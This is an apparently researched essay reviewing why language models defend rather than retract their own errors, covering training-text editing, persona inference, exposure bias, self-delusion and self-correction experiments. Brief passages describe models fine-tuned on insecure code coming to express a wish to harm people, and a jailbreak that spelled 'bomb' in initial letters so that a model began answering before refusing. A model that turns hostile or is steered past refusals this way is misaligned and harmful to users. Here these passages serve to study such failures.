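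Experiments on base models also suggest that web text teaches something about correction. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested how partly trained models handled deliberately inserted errors. The models sometimes pointed out an error explicitly, and did so more often as pretraining went on. The researchers were surprised by how much reflection they found in models trained on ordinary web data, and they leave open which data it came from. Pages where one person corrects another are a plausible source, and would explain why a model can criticise a flawed argument it is shown but not habitually retract its own.

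A large number of examples can teach a model how to write a retraction without making it likely to write one. The probability that a model gives to "Sorry, that was wrong" after a false claim depends mainly on how often such words, rather than something else, follow similar claims in the training text. If 49,000 writers retracted a mistake and many millions carried on as if theirs were true, the model would learn from both groups but would be far more likely to carry on.

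## Why would learning from edited text make a model defend its errors?

In the first version of their paper, from May 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested that models snowball because training teaches them to continue a text consistently with what is already there. The 2024 version adds that someone answering a question may make and fix several mistakes while drafting, none of which appear in the finished answer. They think that learning from such answers biases a model towards treating its own earlier text as correct, so that it will "double down on previous hallucinations".

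Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the same idea in *Physics of Language Models* by asking why a model that can fix a mistake afterwards doesn't fix it immediately. They conjecture that the training text contains almost no errors followed immediately by their corrections. They explain in a footnote that writers who notice an error "will simply delete the error line in the final article".

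Other writers had noticed the same gap. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) says that most training text records the outcome of a decision and leaves out the process. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) points out that people spent hours or days on much of the text that a model has to predict on the fly, though his argument was about how hard prediction is, not about retraction.

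None of them estimates how much difference deletion should make. A simple calculation gives some idea.

### How deletion changes what follows an error

Suppose that writers notice a share d of their errors. They leave a share v of the noticed errors on the page with a correction and delete the rest. Of all the errors they make, a share dv stays visible with a correction, and a share 1 − d stays visible without one because the writer never noticed. The share of visible errors that a retraction follows is therefore:

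r = dv / (dv + 1 − d)

The table applies this to 1,000 errors by writers who notice 80% of them. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured d or v for web text.

| Share of noticed errors left on the page with a correction (v) | Visible errors with a retraction | Visible errors without one | Share retracted (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 200 | 4% |

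The writers are equally good at noticing errors in every row, but the share of those errors they delete varies, and this changes the kind of error that is left. When v is 0.01, the writers believed 200 of the 208 visible errors. People who believe a claim go on to give reasons for it, so a model trained on their text learns that reasons usually come next.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds: r/(1 − r) = v × d/(1 − d). Deletion multiplies the odds of a retraction by v, for any d. The speakers Levelt recorded could not delete anything, so v was 1, and they corrected about 46% of their wrong colour names. If they had been writing and had deleted 99% of the errors they noticed, readers would have seen a retraction after fewer than 1% of the remaining errors.

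Retractions can become more common when writers are more careful. With v still at 0.01, raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 raises r from 4% to 16%, because fewer unnoticed errors remain. Careful writers probably also delete more of the errors they notice, which lowers r. The formula also ignores people who notice an error but leave it in, out of laziness or to deceive, and they would lower r further.

A bigger complication is that the false claims in training text aren't labeled. For example, a set of drafts might contain 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. The writers notice 40 of the 50, delete 36 and leave four in place with a correction. The published text then has 964 claims, including 14 false ones, four of which are retracted. A model that could tell exactly which claims were false could learn that a retraction follows 29% of them. If it couldn't tell at all, it could learn only that a retraction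 follows about 0.4% of all claims (four in 964), and it would go on to support nearly everything it wrote.

Deletion makes retractions about ten times rarer for the second model, but they would have been rare anyway, following only 4% of claims. The hypothesis matters most for a model that detects its errors while writing, since without deletion such a model would have learned to retract most of them.

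This formula can reproduce the retraction rates that Yang and Jia measured in chat models, which ranged from 1.5% to about 25%. If d is 0.8, v would have to be between 0.4% and 8%. But v is unknown and could be set to match almost any rate, so the fit is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### What kind of writer would say this?

Edited text could also lead a model to defend errors in a second way. Knowing who wrote a passage makes the rest of it easier to predict, because people are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that pretraining therefore teaches models to simulate the people in the corpus. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

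In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show how this could happen. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single writer. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote each one.

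The encyclopedia as a whole was contradictory, but most of the articles the network wrote were not. About 31% were consistent with the first kind of author and 33% with the second, while 36% were consistent only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind, the network wrote that kind of text 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the kind of author, and that representation affected what it wrote.

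For ordinary text, Andreas gives the example of a model that has happened to write "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, and the model's training text contains very little about it. To continue plausibly, the model still has to predict what else such a person would believe. In symbols, where w stands for a possible writer:

P(next words | text) = sum over w of P(w | text) × P(next words | text, w)

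The first factor comes from the deletion calculation. If v is 0.1, about 71% of visible false claims come from writers who never noticed the error, and if v is 0.01, about 96% do. This share grows as the text continues without a retraction. Suppose v is 0.1 and nine in ten retractions come in the very next sentence. Of the 208 errors not retracted there, only eight will ever be retracted, so the chance of a retraction falls from 29% to about 4%. After a model has written one sentence supporting a false claim, it should therefore assign a higher probability to another than it did before.

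This could also explain why a model writes a claim that it rejects in a new conversation. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who plays someone by guessing which errors that person will make. Guessing them correctly doesn't mean she is as prone to error herself. Similarly, a model might start listing factors after "9677 is not prime" because a writer who believed the sentence would do so, but nothing in a new conversation about the number 13 suggests such a writer.

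Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to show that a model can answer questions about an object without having chosen one. A person playing the game picks an object and answers questions about it. A model told to think of an object only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and has the model generate the final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with the answers so far. GPT-4 may likewise have written that 9677 was not prime before it had chosen any factors.

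Researchers could use the same method on snowballed claims. Shanahan and colleagues say that regenerated replies vary a good deal when a model is making things up, but stay much the same when it has stored wrong information. If GPT-4 had given 13 × 745 on one attempt and 7 × 1382 on the next, it would have been making up factors to fit its "No". Getting the same factors every time would point to something specific about the number, such as the digits that prompted a factor of 103 in another model's answer.

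### Do real models infer a writer?

Andreas's best evidence from a large model comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and gave some truthful examples, this rose to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought it below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model's answers depended partly on who seemed to be giving them.

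However, a more truthful writer doesn't necessarily retract errors. Most of what a real Professor Smith has published will have been edited, so a model could learn that experts are usually right and that they almost never write "Sorry, that was wrong". If so, asking a model to answer as an expert might reduce its errors but make it less likely to admit the ones that remain. This is an inference from the hypothesis, and the TruthfulQA experiment did not test it.

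Real models also write text that no coherent author would. Andreas quotes a passage in which GPT-3 wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas interprets such errors as failures to infer or use a writer's beliefs, and stresses that the experiments cover only narrow parts of what a person believes or wants.

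Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss base models and leave open how far the idea applies after post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies it to assistants. It proposes that post-training refines one of the characters a base model can simulate, and that each training example changes that character according to what sort of person would give the example's answer.

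Their evidence includes models that expressed a wish to harm people after researchers trained them to write insecure code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when nobody asked for it to be insecure. These results come from training on many examples, so they support the inferred-writer account of a single false sentence only indirectly.

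The tendency for false claims to follow one another also grows with model size. Across all the answers Chakrabarti examined, including those whose claims were all true or all false, the smallest model's claims were 1.28 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. For the largest model, they were 2.85 times as likely. This would happen if larger models are better at working out what kind of writer they are continuing, but also if their errors were more concentrated in the topics they know least about.

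### Where the argument is weak

Models make many errors that a person would not. *ARCANA* (2026), which compares people and models on grid puzzles, describes a model that shifted part of a picture by one column. People make similar slips, but this one broke a drawing of a cup apart, which a person would have seen at once. A typical human slip was a single missing square in a fish's tail. If nobody has ever published an error like the model's, the training text contains no record of what people write after one.

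Models also don't need to learn errors from people. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a well-trained base model should still make certain kinds of error because it has to generalise beyond the text it has seen. Ye and colleagues found that small models they trained only on correct solutions still made mistakes.

Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in some everyday reasoning problems changed the accuracy of both people and 46 open models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' errors on grid puzzles were spread across error types in a human-like pattern, although order affected the models more weakly and less consistently than it affected people.

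The hypothesis doesn't require a model to make the same errors as people. "9677 is not prime" is false, but it has the same form as many true sentences, and a model can learn from those how such a sentence usually continues. The next claim, 13 × 745 = 9677, is harder to explain because a person would probably notice that it is wrong. For errors that writers notice 99% of the time, the formula gives a retraction rate of about 50% even when v is only 0.01. If a model recognised such errors as it wrote and followed the pattern in human text, it should retract obvious errors much more often than subtle ones. GPT-4 gave this factorisation without correcting it, which suggests either that it had not recognised the error or that the formula leaves out something important.

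Training text is also full of people correcting each other, so models don't learn from it to treat everything that came before as correct. But these corrections usually come after a new username or a quotation, and a model can learn from this that corrections often follow a change of speaker.

In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who had never seen a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum. It wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then wrote "This is incorrect" and explained why. GPT-3 had generated the false prediction itself, but it could correct it without contradicting the narrator because the story presented the prediction as Pat's.

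The corpus also contains some self-corrections. These are evidence against the claim that models never learned how to retract, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that models give retractions a low probability. A model that never learned to retract needs new examples, while one that rarely retracts might need only a different prompt, or a reward when it does.

Finally, the explanation Zhang and colleagues gave in 2023 may be enough on its own. Most published claims are true, and their authors go on to support them. A model that learned this pattern would support its false claims too, even if writers had never deleted an error. Models may also defend errors because training never taught them to be more suspicious of their own guesses than of a human author's text. To show that deletion matters, researchers would need to compare models trained on edited text with models trained on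 unedited text, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If edited text is the cause, base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, should seldom retract their own errors unless the prompt encourages it. If base models retract freely and assistants do not, post-training is the more likely cause. Testing this requires base models that saw little worked reasoning in training, which rules out many recent ones.

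Under the inferred-writer account, the retraction rate should also depend on the kind of text the model seems to be continuing. A prompt that looks like a verbatim transcript or rough notes should produce more retractions than one that looks like an encyclopedia article, even if both contain the same false claim. A model trained mainly on verbatim transcripts should likewise retract more often than one trained on finished articles. Neither result would follow if models defended errors only because they couldn't recognise them.

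If edited text teaches models to defend their errors, they should also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. A fair test would present the same false sentence once as the model's own words and once as somebody else's, so that the error is equally hard to recognise. The gap should appear in base models too. A gap found only in assistants might instead exist because they learned separately how to respond to a user's mistakes.

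Adding retractions to the training text should help. Zhang and colleagues suggested this in 2023, proposing examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then the right solution. Ye and colleagues call an error with its immediate correction "retry data", and they point out that training on it could teach a model to make mistakes as well as correct them, because training raises the probability of every token in the example, including the wrong ones.

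In an encouraging early result, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on 500,000 four-number Countdown puzzles. One model learned from only the best solution to each puzzle. The other learned from records of searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and only about 57% of these searches reached the target. On new combinations of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% of the puzzles, and the one trained on the best solutions solved 26%.

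The search records do not contain retractions in the ordinary sense, though, because trying a sum that leads nowhere is not the same as stating something false. The model trained on perfect solutions also had to choose correctly every time, while the other could try several possibilities before reaching its length limit, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. Even a clear benefit from real retractions would not prove that their absence had caused the problem, because new examples can change a model's behaviour whatever its original cause. The comparison between a model's own errors and other people's is a better test of the cause, provided that the model can recognise the error equally well in both cases.

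## Does a model treat its own earlier words as evidence?

The edited-text hypothesis is that models defend early errors because of what their training text leaves out, but a rival explanation is that imitation itself is the cause. A model learns by continuing text that people wrote, then has to continue text that it wrote itself. This change alone might lead it to support its errors, even if people published every draft.

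### Learning from someone else's path

During pretraining, the text before each prediction is always the human author's, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In use, it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces its formal treatment to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues.

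The same problem arises when a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings don't show what to do at the edge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the program departs from what the driver would do with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation the driver would have been in. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the recordings never went, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on:

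expected mistakes ≤ Tε + (T − 1)ε + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

This is within Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε, and it grows with the square of the length. If ε is 0.001, the worst case is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200. A program that always recovered at the next step would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that some tasks really are this bad. They also describe a remedy called DAgger. The program drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on those answers. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, if the expert could get back on course within a few steps. For a language model, the equivalent would be a person who reads the model's "9677 is not prime" and writes the best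 next sentence, but pretraining text contains very few examples of this.

Later theory suggests that quadratic growth can sometimes be avoided. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models train on. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the total error need only grow linearly with length. Human writers vary more, since two people can continue the same text differently. For experts who vary like this, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, but growth becomes linear again under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

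These results assume that the network can match the expert exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025) drop that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and prove that any next-token training objective can then leave a model worse than the best one the network could represent, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. No real network matches human writers exactly, so the theory allows errors to compound. But a "mistake" here is any departure from what the expert would do, which is much broader than a false statement. None of these proofs implies that a model will argue for its mistake.

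### A guess that becomes testimony

A different fault of imitation would produce this. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls it self-delusion, and it would affect even a model that predicted human text perfectly.

Imagine a model that cannot tell whether some number is prime. It thinks the odds are even and happens to write "not prime". In its training text, people who called a number "not prime" had usually checked, and they were right 95% of the time. The model now has to predict what comes next, with "not prime" in its input. If it reads those words as it would read a person's, it should conclude that the number is composite with a probability of 95%:

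(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

But the guess adds no information about the number. If the model made 1,000 such guesses, about 500 would be false, yet the model would assign each one a 95% probability of being true. It would then list factors, because it treats the number as almost certainly composite.

The calculation is correct for text written by people, whose statements depend on facts that they know and the model does not. It is wrong when the model chose the words itself without knowing those facts. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own output as an intervention, written do("not prime"), meaning that the words are in the text because the model put them there. The probability then stays at 50%. The model should still update on anything that happens afterward, such as a user's reply.

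They illustrate the difference with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A program that imitates the expert without being told which arm is best, and treats its own choices as the expert's, tends to get stuck. Choosing arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by six. If arm 3 then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of only three, so they are still twice what they were before the choice. In two of the three published runs, the program settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its choices as interventions, it found the best arm in all three.

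More training data of the same kind would not help, because the program already predicts the expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues propose training a model on what an expert would have said after the model's own choices, as DAgger does, though for a different reason. They also note that self-delusion has little effect when the input already reveals what the expert knew. The digits 9677 do, in principle, reveal whether the number is prime, but a model that has to answer in one step can't work it out, so the fact is effectively hidden from it.

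Ortega and colleagues derived all this for an ideal predictor, and the conversation with a deluded fast-food assistant that opens their paper is imaginary. To test a real model, an experimenter could insert "prime" or "not prime" at random as the model's answer about a number it cannot classify, then measure how much the insertion changes the model's probability that the number is prime. A large change would be evidence of self-delusion, as long as the measurement captures what the model treats as true and not just which words usually come next.

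### Must accuracy fall exponentially?

A popular argument goes further and holds that autoregressive models are bound to fail at long answers. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer beyond recovery, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the length at which this probability falls to one half, which is about 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and 700 at 0.1%.

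The algebra is right, but Miranda points out that it holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and recovery is impossible. LeCun stated the independence assumption openly on a slide with the words "assuming independence of errors", quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Snowballing contradicts that assumption, because one error makes the next more likely. This can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong but the errors come in runs of ten. A run then starts at only about one token in 1,000, and roughly 90% of 100-token answers contain no error. The probability of a perfect answer depends only on how often a first error occurs, so it is the same whether the model then retracts the error or defends it.

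Dependence between errors can also make accuracy worse than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single right answer and found that accuracy dropped sharply at some length, typically between 10 and 300 items, which is far less text than the models can take in. The number of errors grew more than proportionally with length. The paper attributes this to errors at different positions influencing one another, but its mathematical model also lets later errors affect earlier ones, which cannot happen in autoregressive writing.

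The error rate isn't constant either. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become very rare as the text grows. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are always right, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time. If every token had that error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also claim that the chance of a fully correct answer usually doesn't decay exponentially with length, based on their hypothesis that the number of difficult tokens grows more slowly than the text. But they also describe the share of such tokens as stable, which would make the decay exponential, only much slower.

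The assumption most relevant to retraction is that errors are permanent. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Miranda proposes an alternative model in which the text is either on track or off track and can move both ways. If it leaves the track with a probability of 1% at each token and returns with a probability of 10%, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. These numbers are illustrative. Miranda suggests comparing the two models on real data but does not report a result.

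Whether recovering from an error counts also depends on how success is defined. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives its results for autoregressive writing from a measure on which adding tokens can never bring an answer closer to the correct one. On such a measure, the correction in "9677 is not prime. Sorry, that was wrong, it is" does not improve the answer, although most readers would end up with the right one.

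### Errors that follow errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in a model's history lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

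The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With no errors in the history, the largest models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of injected errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy from a long history, but not the loss from a history full of errors.

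At first sight, this looks like a model taking its own words as evidence, but the scoring suggests otherwise. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that believed a false total and added the next number correctly would lose nothing. So the models did not merely inherit wrong totals. They became worse at adding. (A model that went back to the true total would also be marked wrong, but these models could not add more than about six numbers without writing out their reasoning, so this is unlikely to explain much.)

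More likely, the model makes further errors because a transcript full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the argument that a model infers what kind of writer produced the text it is continuing. Self-conditioning is therefore good evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones, but weak evidence for self-delusion.

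The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The history may instead have influenced the models less, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and the system removed the reasoning from previous turns. Cutting older turns out of the input also helped a model that did not reason. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

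The researchers also looked for the pattern in failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These figures come from reading descriptions of the failures, and the researchers warn that which steps count as correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement.

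### The pull to finish a sentence

A model's internal processes may also make it harder to stop halfway through a claim. In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The request spelled out "bomb" in the first letters of other words, and the model began to answer before it had worked out what the user was asking for. The researchers found that internal features promoting correct grammar and consistency with the text so far kept the model going until the end of its sentence, and it refused in the next one.

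The speakers Levelt recorded usually stopped at or just after the word they corrected. A model that has to finish its sentence before correcting an error will say more in support of the error than they did. But the pull toward finishing a sentence can't explain why a model defends a claim for several sentences, because it could retract the claim at the end of each one. The experiment also concerned a harmful request, so it is evidence only by analogy about what happens when a model starts a false sentence.

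### When another model takes over the error

Many systems now pass text through a chain of models, each working from the previous one's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in such a chain. The first agent extracted numbers from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. The researchers altered the numbers after the first agent had finished, typically by 15% to 40%.

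When GPT-4o was asked to look for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, it flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. In Singh and Pawar's example, a company's costs of $63.1 billion are misstated as $71.2 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the one after that attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. The calculation and explanation then appear to support the error, just as the incorrect factorization 13 × 745 appeared to support the claim that 9677 is not prime.

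Some of the fall in detection may have a more harmless cause, since a judge can't flag a wrong figure that the report no longer contains. In a similar chain built on another model, only about 61% of the planted errors were still present at the end, even without any checking. Singh and Pawar also found that 16.2% of errors survived when they checked the numbers after every agent, compared with 58.4% when they checked only at the end. But the check at the end could not correct anything, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the checking is done.

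*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. In chains of three agents, the score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But the last agent's score matches the LLaMA model's overall score to six decimal places, and the first agents' average score exactly equals GPT-5.3's. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA last, so the improvement could be a difference between the models.

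Neither experiment shows a model defending its own words. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the later agents had no access to the filings and had to rely on what they received. Their results do suggest that a model can build support for an error it did not make, which requires no special bias toward its own text.

### Telling the explanations apart

The imitation and edited-text explanations both predict that a model will usually support a false claim it has just made. An experiment to tell them apart has to vary something that changes the prediction of only one.

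Self-delusion can turn a guess into a conviction, but it has little effect on solid knowledge. Suppose a model would normally be 99.9% sure that 13 does not divide 9677. If it then states that 13 does divide 9677, and treats that statement as coming from a writer who is right 95% of the time, it should still be about 98% sure that the statement is false. If a model has clearly recognised a claim as false and still defends it, edited text is the better explanation, because people who publish such a claim rarely take it back in the same text. Self-delusion is enough to explain the defence when the model is unsure. The models Yang and Jia tested mostly seemed to treat their wrong answers as true, which fits self-delusion better.

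Comparing how a base model responds to its own errors and to other people's would also help distinguish these explanations. If edited text is the cause, the model should correct other writers more readily than itself. If the model is only treating its own words as human testimony, the same claim from an equally reliable writer should influence it just as much.

Several other findings fit both explanations. Writers of edited text finish their sentences, so a model could have learned from them to finish its own. Text with many mistakes tends to contain more, whether or not its author deleted some, so self-conditioning doesn't favour either explanation. Even if reinforcement learning fixed the problem, the reason would be unclear, because it trains a model on its own errors and can also reward the retractions that the corpus lacked.

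Comparing a model trained on edited text with one trained on unedited text would not by itself separate the two explanations, because editing also makes published claims more reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 draft claims, 95% were true before editing, compared with about 98.5% of those published. A model that treated its own guess as a published claim would therefore give it more weight than one that treated it as a draft. Under both explanations, the model trained on edited text would defend its errors more, unless the experimenters adjusted the two sets of text so that claims were equally likely to be true when they first appeared.

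## Does a model notice its error while it is still writing?

Models may also fail to retract a claim because they don't notice anything wrong with it while they are writing. The speakers Levelt recorded left 254 wrong colour names uncorrected, presumably in most cases because they hadn't heard the mistake. If models are similar, they rarely retract because they rarely notice their errors, regardless of what their training text left out.

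The best reason to take this question seriously is that for a long time models were bad at finding their own mistakes, even when asked to.

### Asking a model to check its work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without any hint about whether the first answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62% to 36.5% after two. Every model was less accurate after the reviews on every test it took.

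Earlier papers had reported large improvements, but in some of those experiments the program used the answer key to stop the reviewing as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when reviewing was stopped this way, but fell to 38.1% after one review without the answer key.

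GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers, probably because a request to review an answer suggests that something is wrong with it. If it had only failed to notice its errors, it would have kept its answers and stayed at 75.8%. The wording of the request also mattered. Llama-2 scored 58% on GSM8K when asked to verify its answer and explain, but 43.5% when asked to report any serious problems. These experiments are good evidence that the models couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but they don't measure how often a model notices an error without being asked to look.

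*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports the opposite result, as long as the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. But Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature. They told the models that the answer might be correct or incorrect, and the models' accuracy still fell.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no major work in which prompting alone produced reliable self-correction on general tasks. Some apparent successes had used a poor prompt for the first answer, which left plenty to improve. Models could usually fix an answer when they received reliable feedback, but they couldn't generate that feedback themselves. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians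 born in New York, where a model can check one name at a time.

Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the models, a second look improved the results on every benchmark. The largest improvement was on SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are easier to check than to find. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

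Models can now correct their reasoning when prompted, although they are still much better at it when they can check the answer mechanically. Stav and colleagues didn't compare their method with drawing several independent answers, so some of the improvement may come simply from having a second attempt. Models should now find it easy to catch an error like the false claim that 13 × 745 is 9677 on a second look.

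### Finding the mistake and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues tested whether models can find a mistake separately from whether they can correct it. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each, mostly with human annotators. In one chain, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" while putting four words in alphabetical order. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on such cases. The researchers then asked five models to name the step with the first mistake, or to report that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

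To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it was located, the researchers told the program where the mistake was. The program removed that step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 wrote a different step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. When the program chose a step at random instead, the same procedure corrected 5% to 22%.

PaLM 2 never had to retract anything in this experiment, because the error was removed from its input before it tried again. The result is often cited as evidence that models fail to correct errors because they can't find them, but it would look the same if the obstacle were the presence of the error in the text.

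*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first mistake in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) suggests this is partly because the first step that looks wrong may not be where the mistake happened. For example, a minus sign dropped in line two may go unnoticed until a length comes out negative in line six.

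A model can write "That can't be right, a length can't be negative" without knowing that the error is in line two. Poor scores for locating errors are therefore weaker evidence about retraction than they seem. They are better evidence about whether the model could repair the solution afterwards.

### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

If failure to notice errors were the main obstacle to correcting them, we would expect more capable models to correct a larger share. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports the reverse, which it calls the accuracy-correction paradox, in three older models tested on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and, when told to check its work, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). The paper suggests that this is because stronger models make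 fewer but deeper errors.

The experiment doesn't establish this. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 if it had fixed three more errors, and a model with GPT-3.5's rate would fix five or fewer out of 30 about 15% of the time by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results after up to three rounds of checking, when DeepSeek had fixed 20% of its errors and the other two models more than 60%. But the models weren't correcting the same errors. DeepSeek's 30 were probably among the hardest problems in the set, and any problems with a wrong answer in the answer key would make up a larger share of its errors than of the others'. A fair comparison would use only problems that all three models got wrong.

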